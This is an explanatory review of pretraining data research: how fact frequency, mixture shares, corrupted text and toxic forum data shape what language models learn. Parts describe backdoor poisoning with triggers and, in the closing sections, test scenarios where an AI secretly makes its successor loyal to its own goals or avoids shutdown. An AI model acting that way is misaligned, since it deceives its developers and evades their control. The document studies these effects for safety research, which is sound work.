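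Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted 120 invented passages into the training data of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote the passages in the style of Wikipedia, on subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. The researchers resumed training from saved checkpoints and inserted 40 passages ten times each in identical form, 40 ten times each in different wordings, and 40 only once. They spaced the repeats 100 updates apart and, after 1,000 updates, trained the models for another 1,500 on ordinary text alone.

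For each passage, the researchers tracked the log-probability of the final words in 15 test sentences. Five sentences came from the passage itself, five paraphrased it, and five combined several of its statements. After each exposure to the passage, the log-probability rose over the next few dozen updates and then fell, and the next exposure added to whatever gain remained. The gains were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model but no larger at later checkpoints, so having trained on more text did not help a model learn a new fact faster.

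The fading fits a simple formula:

R(t) = a × log₁₀(T/t)

R is the fraction of the accumulated gain that remains t updates after its peak, a is the speed of forgetting, and T is the number of updates after which nothing remains. Every tenfold increase in t lowers R by the same amount. Chang and colleagues call T the learnability threshold. If a fact appears less often than once every T updates, each gain disappears before the next one, so the gains don't accumulate.

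### A fact seen every 1,000 updates or every 10,000

The table uses the checkpoints at about 500 billion tokens, with reworded passages and paraphrased test sentences. The last two rows follow from the formula. Each update processed about 4.2 million tokens.

| | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of forgetting, a | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Learnability threshold, T | about 5,200 updates | about 21,000 updates |
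| Gain left after 1,000 updates | 19% | 30% |
| Gain left after 10,000 updates | 0% | 7% |

When a fact appears once every 10,000 updates, the smaller model loses everything it gained from one exposure before the next. Training on one trillion tokens would include about 24 exposures. Training on two trillion would double that to 48, but the gains still wouldn't accumulate.

A fact seen every 1,000 updates is retained better than one seen every 10,000, but its gains also level off if every exposure adds the same amount and the total then fades along the curve until the next exposure. If R is the fraction that remains by the next exposure, the level just before each exposure settles at R/(1 − R) times the gain from a single exposure. In the larger model, that multiple is 0.43 for a fact seen every 1,000 updates and 0.08 for one seen every 10,000. After the first few exposures, more at the same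 spacing add almost nothing to this level. Chang and colleagues expect the gains for frequent facts to keep accumulating until the model can state them, which would require repetition to make gains more durable than this calculation assumes.

The interval between evenly spaced exposures is the corpus size divided by the number of exposures. If the corpus grows fivefold and the number of exposures stays the same, so does the interval grow fivefold, and the larger model keeps 14% of its gain from one exposure to the next instead of 30%. Getting back to 30% takes five times as many exposures, so g is 1. For the 7-billion-parameter model, exposures must be no more than about 87 billion tokens apart for gains to accumulate. That requires two exposures in a compute-optimal corpus of 140 billion tokens and about 170 in a corpus of 15 trillion.

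These thresholds are rough, so the existence of a threshold is more believable than any particular value for it. The researchers followed the forgetting for only about 1,500 updates, and T is very sensitive to a. If the full gain remains one update after the peak, T equals 10^(1/a), so lowering a from 0.23 to 0.20 would raise T from about 22,000 updates to 100,000.

*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) applies a similar idea to repeated passes over a corpus. If one pass is longer than the model's memory window, the model forgets each text before training on it again.

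Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens and inserted examples of artificial tasks, such as comparing two tokens according to a hidden order. In one experiment, they varied the spacing but kept the count and proportion of examples fixed by inserting N examples every N updates, with N between 1 and 100. Small gaps made almost no difference, but large gaps led to a higher loss on the task. Some of this increase may come from bunching the examples into fewer updates rather than from forgetting between them.

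Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. Huang and colleagues attribute this to interference from ordinary text. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often pushed the parameters along the direction the task used. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the two directions were almost perpendicular, so ordinary text overwrote less of what the model had learned about the task.

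### From almost no recall to most of it

Gu and colleagues looked for a threshold in fully trained models rather than extrapolating one from a forgetting curve. They used biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. Each time a biography appears, its five sentences are in a new order with newly chosen wording. They mixed the biographies with educational web text, trained Pythia models on the mixture, and counted a fact as memorized only if the model completed it exactly, which guessing would achieve 0.44% of the time.

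With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens, small models recalled almost nothing. Above a critical size, accuracy quickly rose past 60%, and the critical size was larger when biographies made up less of the mixture. Raising the share of biographies produced a similar change at a fixed model size. These are the averages of three runs with a 70-million-parameter model:

| Biographies' share of tokens | 10% to 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
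|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Gu and colleagues call this a phase transition, though it is more gradual than the name suggests. The rise from 7.3% to 58.1% as the share grows by half corresponds to a steepness h of about 7 on the S-shaped curve, which is very steep. A 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies changed more abruptly, from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share. The transition also appears in the loss, so the all-or-nothing scoring did not create it.

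Thresholds also appear in tasks other than recall. When the researchers mixed in examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers, models again failed below a critical share of these examples and succeeded above it. A 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 distinct examples, far too few for it to have memorized the test answers.

### Competition for limited capacity

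The small models had more than enough capacity to store the biographies, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain their failure to learn them. The five details in a biography amount to about 46 bits, so 1.28 million biographies need roughly 58 million bits. A 410-million-parameter model can store about 820 million bits, based on the 2 bits per parameter that earlier experiments found.

Gu and colleagues argue that that capacity is better used for the web text. They treat learning as a knapsack problem, in which a well-trained model allocates its capacity to whatever lowers the average loss most. Storing a bit about a fact lowers the loss only when the fact comes up, so the bit's value is proportional to the fact's frequency. The value of using another bit for web text falls as the model grows, because larger models have already captured the most useful patterns.

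Suppose a fact appears once in 10 million tokens, and each appearance saves one bit of loss for every bit stored. Storing a bit of the fact then reduces loss by an average of 0.0000001 bits per token. If storing a bit of web knowledge reduces loss by five times as much, the model should ignore the fact. In a model with ten times the capacity, the reduction from another bit of web knowledge is about 19 times smaller, so storing the fact reduces loss more. Recall jumps because all the biographies in the main experiments are equally frequent and so become worth storing at about the same model size.

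In general, if the loss on web text falls with capacity M as M^(−α), the value of one more bit falls as M^(−α−1). The minimum frequency for learning a fact is therefore

f_min ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283 on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. To test this, they divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with different frequencies and found, for each model size, the first group whose accuracy fell below 80%. The fitted exponent was 1.152, which is close for such an idealized theory. With this exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

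The thresholds from the forgetting experiments provide a loose check on the exponent of 1.152. From OLMo-1B to OLMo-7B, T rises about fourfold while the number of parameters rises 5.9-fold, which implies an exponent of about 0.8. Other combinations of passages and test sentences at the same checkpoints give exponents from 0.5 to 1.6. That range includes 1.152 but is too wide to confirm it. The larger model's lower learning rate may also have slowed its forgetting.

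The theory assumes that training has gone on long enough for the model to find the best allocation, so its formula omits the number of exposures. It therefore cannot be used to show that the number of exposures is irrelevant; evidence for that has to come from runs of different lengths.

Existing models follow the power law only roughly. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency and found that larger Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models had generally learned facts about less popular subjects, though the slope differed between model families. They also used the relationship to estimate GPT-4's size, with a 95% interval of 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

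### What a small test model can miss

Developers often test data on small models before using it in a large one. If the facts are below the small model's threshold, this test can completely fail to show what a larger model would learn. With biographies at 20% of the mixture, the 70-million-parameter model did no better than guessing, and a developer could not have inferred from that score that a larger model could recall most of them.

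More encouragingly, *Domain2Vec* (2025) mixed a web corpus with a knowledge-rich one in several proportions and found that the ranking of the mixtures hardly changed between models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. But it ranked them by average loss on whole validation sets, which contain common and rare material with many different thresholds. Gu and colleagues also expect the transition to be less sharp in mixed sources like these. A ranking by average loss can be right even if the small model has learned none of the rarest facts.

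Small models could still be useful for testing facts if researchers increase a fact's frequency until the model starts to learn it, then extrapolate that threshold, rather than the score, to larger models. Under the fitted power law, a 7-billion-parameter model should need a frequency about 200 times lower than a 70-million-parameter model, although that is a long way to extrapolate.

### Total tokens, number of facts and exposures per fact

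The theory suggests that when facts are too rare to be learned, removing some of them can help the model learn the rest. If the biographies' share of the mixture stays the same, each remaining biography appears more often. Raising that share to 30% instead lowered the 410-million-parameter model's average score on general benchmarks by 2.1 percentage points, while its recall of the biographies stayed near zero.

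The table lists the runs with this model. The exposures and intervals are estimates based on a biography length of about 100 tokens. For the reduced sets, the published accuracies appear to be calculated over all 1.28 million biographies, including those left out of training, so the last column converts them to the share recalled among biographies in the training data.

| Biographies | Share of tokens | Training tokens | Exposures of each | Tokens between exposures | Facts recalled |
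|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 20% | 128 billion | 200 | 640 million | near 0% |
| 1.28 million | 30% | 32 billion | 75 | 430 million | near 0% |
| 800,000 | 20% | 32 billion | 80 | 400 million | 2% |
| 720,000 | 20% | 32 billion | 89 | 360 million | 70% |
| 640,000 | 20% | 32 billion | 100 | 320 million | 74% |
| 1.28 million | 40% | 32 billion | 100 | 320 million | 80% |
| 320,000 | 20% | 32 billion | 200 | 160 million | 93% |

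The interval between exposures predicts recall much better than the number of exposures does. Two hundred exposures produced almost no recall in one run and nearly complete recall in another. The threshold was also about the same, between 360 and 430 million tokens per exposure, whether the experiments raised the share of biographies or discarded some of them.

Two of these runs allow a direct estimate of dilution, because they used the same model size and all 1.28 million biographies. In 32 billion tokens, 100 exposures were enough for 80% recall. In 128 billion tokens, 200 were not enough for any, so

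g > log(200/100) / log(128/32) = 0.5

Each result comes from a single run, but the difference is far larger than the variation between seeds in the 70-million-parameter experiments. For the gibberish backdoor, by contrast, the learning curves imply that g is below about a third. The biography runs were much longer relative to model size, at 78 and 312 tokens per parameter, so the comparison does not show that facts and backdoors would differ under the same training.

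The threshold here also requires much more frequent exposure than the learnability threshold in the forgetting experiments. Scaled up to OLMo-1B with the fitted exponent, it would be about one exposure per 1.2 billion tokens, compared with one per 22 billion. The difference makes sense because a model can retain some trace of a fact between exposures without being able to complete it exactly.

Discarding facts limits what the model can learn, but the model learned the most in total when 720,000 biographies were kept, which left their frequency just above the threshold. If another 80,000 had been kept, it would have learned almost nothing. A developer who does not know the threshold is safer discarding more than seems necessary. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) describes other recent work in which pruning the training data also made better use of a model's limited capacity.

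The other remedy keeps all the facts but states them more briefly. Gu and colleagues took the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, with ten paraphrases of each, and added short entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation. They then continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, keeping the biographies' total share of the training data at 10%. Adding short entries equal to 10% of the original biographies' tokens made the facts appear about twice as often, and the model learned four times as many. At 30%, the facts appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many.

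Compact text does not always work better, though. In *FictionalQA* (2025), structured lists of invented facts improved question answering less than any other kind of document, and models learned the facts better from more varied documents. The two results may be compatible, because Gu and colleagues added their short entries to varied prose instead of replacing the prose with them. A list may be a compact way to add exposures once the model has seen enough ordinary sentences to learn how people ask about the facts.

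### Sharp thresholds and smooth curves

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted paraphrases of 2,048 invented facts, such as what an imaginary company sells, and tested models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy started near chance and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, without a jump. Multiple-choice questions can detect partial learning that exact completion misses, which would smooth the curve.

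The doses may matter even more, because an experiment with nearly all its doses above a threshold would not find one. In the main experiments with 360-million-parameter models, the lowest dose above zero was 20 exposures in a compute-optimal corpus of roughly 7 billion tokens. That is one exposure per 360 million tokens, close to the threshold for Gu and colleagues' slightly larger model.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) uses a single formula, based on model size and topic frequency, to predict how well models recall facts. Individual facts may have sharp thresholds even if average recall rises smoothly, because averaging over facts with different thresholds smooths out the individual jumps.

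Papers disagree more seriously about whether enough exposures can eventually make up for low frequency. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) presents a theory of training on mixtures of real and synthetic text, in which a model learns rare knowledge only after a plateau. In this theory, the plateau ends once the model has seen a fixed number of real samples, whatever their share of the mixture. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) likewise finds that models trained on random sequences memorize the rarer ones later in training.

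For biographies in web text, the delay can be very long. The 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about them even after seeing each one 3,000 times. Random sequences may be an easier case, because they contain no general patterns that would be a better use of the model's capacity.

The experiment in which Bordt and Pawelczyk adjusted the dose during training gives a rough idea of how much text a larger model needs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 25% of questions about the invented texts correctly after training on about 6.5 million tokens of paraphrases per text, or about 0.003% of the corpus for each. Because the experiment used only one corpus size, it is unclear whether the token count or the share of the corpus would carry over to a larger run.

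The language of an exposure can matter as much as its frequency. Gaber and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Arabic and estimated that an exposure in the other language helped only 0.9% as much as an exposure in the language of the test. By that estimate, 1,000 Arabic documents about a fact would help the model answer an English question about as much as nine English ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was still only 5.9%.

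## How models respond to the share of a whole data source

Most of the experiments so far, including those with 250 poisoned documents, insert so little text that the rest of the corpus barely changes. Developers also have to decide what share of a corpus should be web text, code or books, and a single source can make up half of the data. Testing several values for a source's share is also a dose-response experiment, but the shares must add up to 100%, so raising one lowers at least one other.

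### What gives way when one share rises

Suppose a corpus contains 70 billion tokens of web text, 10 billion of code and 20 billion of books, and a researcher wants to double the code. The table shows three ways to do it, in billions of tokens.

| | Web | Code | Books | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mixture | 70 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Replace web text | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Shrink web text and books equally | 62.2 | 20 | 17.8 | 100 |
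| Add code and keep the rest | 70 | 20 | 20 | 110 |

If the model then predicts novels less well, the cause may be the extra code or, in the third row, the missing books. In the last row no data is removed, but the model trains for 10% longer, and web text and books still become smaller shares of its data. More runs don't solve this, because with M sources only M − 1 shares can vary independently. A curve for code therefore always shows the effect of replacing other data with code, or of adding code and training for longer.

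Sources can also compete for a model's limited capacity, as the invented biographies did with web text. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) names this competition as one of two factors that determine the loss on each source. Adding code could therefore worsen the model's predictions on books even if the number of book tokens stayed the same.

### An exponential law for mixtures

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for a formula that takes the whole mixture into account. For a fixed model size and number of training tokens, they propose

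L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 × r_1 + t_i2 × r_2 + … + t_iM × r_M)

Here L_i is the loss on held-out text from source *i*, and r_j is source *j*'s share of the training data. The constant c_i is the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, and k_i scales the rest. Each t_ij describes how training on source *j* affects the loss on source *i*. If t_ij is negative, the loss falls as the share of *j* rises.

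Ye and colleagues found the exponential in a pilot study with two sources, GitHub code and web pages. They trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures, from 25% to 75% code. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on each source, the logarithm of the remainder fell linearly as that source's share rose. They rejected a power law, the usual choice for scaling, because it goes to infinity as a share approaches zero. A model that has never trained on code still has a finite loss on it, because it learns something useful from other text.

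In an invented example with code and web text, suppose the losses are

code loss = 1.0 + 1.2 × exp(−3 × code share)

web loss = 2.5 + 1.2 × exp(−1.5 × web share)

| Code share | Web share | Code loss | Web loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 1.57 | 2.89 | 2.23 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.27 | 3.07 | 2.17 |
| 75% | 25% | 1.13 | 3.32 | 2.23 |

As the share of code increases, each loss moves steadily in one direction, but their average is U-shaped, with its minimum at about 49% code. The best mixture depends on how much weight each source gets in the average.

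The formula also shows why the curve cannot isolate code. The first equation has no term for web text, as if web text had no effect on the code loss. But because the two shares add up to 1, exactly the same predictions come from

code loss = 1.0 + 0.44 × exp(−2 × code share + 1 × web share)

in which web text appears to do harm, and from

code loss = 1.0 + 3.26 × exp(−4 × code share − 1 × web share)

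in which it appears to help. No amount of data on these mixtures could tell the three apart. In general, adding the same number to every t_ij and adjusting k_i changes nothing, so only the differences between the t values mean anything.

Ye and colleagues fitted the law to five broad sources and report that most pairs of sources were nearly unrelated, while dialogue helped with internet text and symbolic data (code and mathematics) conflicted with prose. The data can support the claim that symbolic text is worse for prose than whatever it replaces, but this design can't show whether symbolic text does any harm in itself.

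### From small runs to a larger one

The law predicts unseen mixtures well at a fixed scale. Ye and colleagues fitted it to 24 mixtures of three sources and tested it on eight others. The average error was below 0.01 for books and web pages and 0.037 for code, where guessing the middle of the observed range would have been off by 0.88.

But fitting the law requires training many models, which is impractical at large sizes, so Ye and colleagues combined it with ordinary scaling laws. They wanted to find the mixture of seven sources that would give a 1-billion-parameter model the lowest loss on The Pile after 100 billion tokens. They first tried 40 mixtures on 70-million-parameter models and kept the 20 that gave the most accurate fit. They then trained models of four sizes, up to 410 million parameters, on 30 billion tokens of each mixture. For each mixture, they used one power law to extrapolate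 the loss to 100 billion tokens and another to extrapolate it to 1 billion parameters. Finally, they fitted the mixing law to the 20 extrapolated losses and solved for the best mixture.

After 73% of the training steps, the resulting model matched the final loss of a model trained on the default mixture. By extrapolation, the default model would have needed 48% more steps to reach the new model's final loss. This large gain is hard to attribute to any one source because all seven shares changed. For example, the share of Common Crawl web pages fell from 67% to 12.5%, and that of arXiv papers rose from 2.5% to 25%.

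The predicted losses were lower than the real ones, and Ye and colleagues attribute this underestimate to the two power laws, not the mixing law. The predictions correctly ranked the optimized mixture ahead of the default, but ranking two mixtures is a weak test.

Finding the best mixture for a small model and using it for the large one takes less compute. This assumes that mixtures rank in the same order at both sizes, which *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes as the core assumption of RegMix. Ye and colleagues found that the rankings of 20 mixtures shifted with both model size and training length, although the general trend held. *Domain2Vec* found almost no change in its rankings, so stability probably depends on how different the mixtures are, as those that perform similarly are more likely to swap places.

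### Laws that include model size and corpus size

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put everything into one equation. Their simpler version, the additive law, predicts the loss on a chosen kind of text as

L = E + 1/(C_1 × r_1^γ_1 + … + C_M × r_M^γ_M) + A/P^α + B/D^β

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This is the compute-optimal formula with an extra term for the mixture. The best mixture is the same at every scale because the extra term contains neither P nor D. In the joint law, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best shares can change as models and corpora grow.

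The researchers fitted both laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of 3-billion-parameter models trained on new mixtures. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the loss.

| Text | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Common Crawl | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Books | 0.80 | 1.19 |
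| GitHub | 1.17 | 2.51 |
| arXiv | 2.09 | 1.62 |
| Wikipedia | 4.45 | 2.09 |
| Average | 1.39 | 1.30 |

The joint law contains the additive law as a special case, so it had to fit the small models more closely. On the larger models, it was better for only two of the seven kinds of text. An error of 4% is also larger than the improvement in the invented example, where moving from 25% code to the 50:50 mixture lowered the average loss by less than 3%. If the error is similar for every mixture, the law still ranks the mixtures correctly, but we can't tell from the table whether it is.

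Most of this error comes from the change of scale. When Shukor and colleagues kept the model at 200 million parameters and predicted only new mixtures, their formula was off by 0.12% to 0.19%, and the exponential law by 0.21% to 0.44%. Either formula would be accurate enough for most purposes.

Later papers report further improvements. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) argues that earlier laws extrapolate poorly to large models and proposes one in which model size and mixture interact nonlinearly. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, the paper's own law chose better mixtures than the exponential and additive laws in all four settings tested. Each new law tends to perform best in the paper that introduces it. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also found that existing methods often set the parameters of their mixing laws inaccurately. An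 independent comparison on the same large runs would be more convincing.

Suppose a developer wants a model of fixed size to reach a certain loss on code. Under the additive law, once the corpus is so large that B/D^β is close to zero, the required share of code stays the same however much larger the corpus gets. The number of code tokens needed then grows in proportion to the corpus, so g approaches 1. In smaller corpora g is lower, because extra text of any kind still reduces the loss. This pattern is built into the form of the law and was not tested against alternatives, but the law's accuracy is some evidence for it.

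This applies to sources large enough to supply new text throughout training, since Shukor and colleagues assume that no source repeats. Sedova, Seto and colleagues explain in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* that when a source is scarce, too small a share gives the model too little exposure to it, while too large a share repeats the same examples until the model overfits.

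### A rising share of corrupted text

Studies of corrupted text usually measure how much it harms the model's performance on everything else. Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data into which they had inserted chat-like exchanges, where a trigger precedes either random characters or a French translation. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text followed a power law in the corrupted share ε, with a non-integer exponent.

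The poisoned and clean models trained on the same total number of tokens, so the poisoned ones had less clean text. This alone would raise their loss roughly in proportion to ε, separately from any damage done by the poison itself. The effect is probably small, since losing 1% of a corpus harms a model very little.

The square law that a smooth model predicts is easiest to see with a single parameter, θ. Suppose the loss on clean text is θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the loss on poisoned text is (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. Training on a mixture minimizes

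(1 − ε) × θ²/2 + ε × (θ − 1)²/2

and the minimum is at θ = ε. The clean loss there is ε²/2, which is 0.00005 with 1% poison and 0.005 with 10%.

If training stops before the clean loss reaches its minimum, the loss curve still has a slope at that point, so a shift proportional to ε changes the loss in proportion to ε. The exponent is then 1, which is still a whole number.

Halder and colleagues propose that fractional exponents come from directions in which the loss is nearly flat. Training adjusts the parameters quickly where the loss curves steeply and very slowly where it is flat. After a training time T, the part of the clean signal not yet learned has shrunk as T^(−β). Meanwhile the influence of the poison has grown as ε × T^γ, because even a weak pull can move the parameters a long way along a flat direction. The two are equal when T is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). At that point each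 is proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)), and the damage grows with their square:

a = 2β/(β + γ)

The exponent is below 2 whenever β is finite, and above 1 if the model learns the clean signal faster than the poison accumulates. The researchers estimated how common nearly flat directions are in a model with 168 million parameters. With their default values for the remaining unknowns, that estimate implies an exponent of about 1.14. Cutting the poison tenfold would then reduce the damage about 14-fold, compared with 100-fold under the square law.

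The measured exponents began near 1 in both smaller and larger models. During training, they rose in the larger models but fell in the smaller ones towards 0, a value at which the dose would hardly matter. Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to a larger mismatch between training and test text in small models.

The derivation gives each dose its own training time, longer for smaller doses, but the experiments compare all doses at about the same number of tokens. At a fixed training time, the theory predicts a linear term plus a squared term, which can look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2 over a narrow range of doses. A fractional exponent alone is therefore not strong evidence for the proposed mechanism. Results for the smaller models also seem to fit an exponent below 1, which the sum cannot produce if both terms are positive. Halder and colleagues acknowledge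 that their link to real language models depends on assumptions, including that training stops near the crossover time.

### Toxic forum text and a best dose in the middle

More unwanted text does not always make the finished model worse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two models at each dose. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

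As expected, the base models produced more toxic text as the share rose from 0% to 20%. The researchers then tried to reduce this toxicity, mainly by steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100, assigned by an automatic rater, for prompts from the ToxiGen dataset. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text.

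| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Medium and strong steering reduced the 4chan model's general ability more than the clean model's. But with only weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model was with strong steering, and it had a much lower loss.

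The steered models were least toxic at a dose of 10%. Toxicity rose at higher doses but stayed below that of the steered clean model. The best dose depended on the treatment. With DPO it was 15%, where toxicity was 26.9, compared with 38.9 at 0%, 27.5 at 10% and 29.3 at 20%. Supervised fine-tuning made little difference at any dose, with scores between 37.5 and 39.3.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those concepts. More examples would give toxicity a more distinct direction in the model's activations. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the activations of the model trained with 25% 4chan than from those of the clean model. This could explain the U-shape if the benefit of a more distinct direction levels off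 while the amount of toxicity to remove keeps growing.

They also tested an automated attack on the models' safeguards. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the model with 10% 4chan. The test used only 200 prompts, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

The dose is also hard to carry over to a larger corpus. Li and colleagues used one model size and one amount of clean text, so the number of 4chan tokens and their share of the data rose together. At 10%, the models trained on about 2 billion tokens of 4chan text. If the effect depends on the number of tokens, 2 billion would still be the right dose for a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, where it would make up about 0.03%. If the effect depends on the share, the developer would need 590 billion. 4chan also differs from C4 in more than toxicity, for example in its informal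 style, so it is uncertain whether the toxic content caused the effect.

### What average loss hides

Without any treatment, a 10% share of 4chan text raised the loss on ordinary web text by only 0.02, or less than 1%. On a second set of prompts, the toxicity score rose from 31 to 46. Comparing the two base models by loss alone would have made them look almost the same.

Average loss can easily miss changes on rare text because it weights each kind of text by how often it occurs. If one kind makes up a millionth of the test set and the loss on it jumps from 2 to 7, the average rises by 0.000005, which is far below the variation between training runs. A backdoor may not change the average at all, because clean test text doesn't contain the trigger. Bordt and Pawelczyk's shared-run model, for example, had two working backdoors but almost the same loss as its control.

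Mixing laws would also miss the sudden thresholds at which models start to recall facts, because they predict average losses with smooth curves. Choosing a mixture by such a law can remove the source of those facts. When Shukor and colleagues used theirs to minimize the loss on OpenHermes, a small dataset of the kind developers use in post-training, the recommended share of Wikipedia was zero, so they set it to 1% by hand. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model had the best overall benchmark results of the four they compared, but we can't tell from those averages which rarely mentioned facts it failed to learn.

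## Documents that depict aligned or misaligned AI in pretraining

Average loss on ordinary text can also miss a change in how a model acts when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. Web text contains a lot of writing about AI, from plots of films in which machines turn on their makers to research papers on deceptive models. A language model learns from this text how an "AI" tends to behave. If developers then train it to answer as an AI assistant, it may behave as the text describes.

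Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, used the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the idea that training data about misaligned AI could make models misaligned (*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, 2025). He still called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. In the comments on his post, one reader suggested fine-tuning a small model on gloomy writing about AI. Another replied that similar evidence already existed, and that it would be more interesting to scatter such text through pretraining data and see whether the effect stayed strong.

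### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

Tice and colleagues ran a large version of that experiment with the four models described earlier. They tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios written by Claude Opus 4.5, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned option always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

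Of these scenarios, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts on AI safety, and 1,503 came from a textbook. For each article scenario, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents imitate news stories, research papers, lectures and science fiction, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The researchers generated no documents for the textbook scenarios, which they used to test generalization.

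Each set contains about 7.5 million documents and 5.5 billion tokens. The researchers added 5 billion tokens to 500 billion tokens of web pretraining and the other 500 million to 50 billion tokens of midtraining, so the dose was about 1% in both stages. A single scenario had about 2 million tokens of matching documents, five times as many as the 250 poisoned documents in the poisoning experiments contained in total.

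The table shows how often each 6.9-billion-parameter base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had a large effect, including on scenarios with no matching documents. The misaligned documents had a small effect on the article scenarios and none on the others.

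The researchers presented every question with its options in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50%. The ordinary model already scored close to that, and the model trained on misaligned documents scored 51%. This could mean that it had learned a slight preference for misaligned actions, or only that it had lost a weak preference for aligned ones.

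Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on the article scenarios, which supports the idea that ordinary text about AI makes models more misaligned. But the filter was deliberately broad and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. Its most frequent triggers included technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". It therefore removed nearly all discussion of AI, and the frightening stories may account for only part of the drop.

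### A tenth of the tokens, added late

Tice and colleagues tested only one dose above zero of each kind of document in full pretraining, so the four models cannot give a dose-response curve. Variants that got documents only in midtraining, or only in the short extra stage after it, received a dose of 500 million tokens. All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the article scenarios. The post-trained models were tested without a system prompt.

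| Documents added | Tokens | Share of text in that stage | Aligned set, before post-training | Aligned set, after | Misaligned set, before | Misaligned set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 44.7 | 34.9 | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 9.2 | 13.2 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| In midtraining only | 500 million | 1% | 6.0 | 24.2 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| After midtraining | 500 million | 50% | 0.9 | 15.2 | 73.5 | 45.7 |

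The late documents had a larger effect on base models with only about a tenth of the tokens. Guessing does not explain the rates of 67% and 74% for the two models trained on late misaligned documents, because both are well above 50%. On the textbook scenarios, the same two models chose the misaligned action 60% and 68% of the time, so the effect of late misaligned documents did generalize.

Moving from the second row to the last cuts the number of documents elevenfold, shifts them to the end of training and raises their local share from 1% to 50%. The extra stage also restarted the learning rate at three-quarters of its pretraining peak. Any of these changes could matter, so the comparison doesn't show that a smaller dose is stronger or that timing alone explains the difference.

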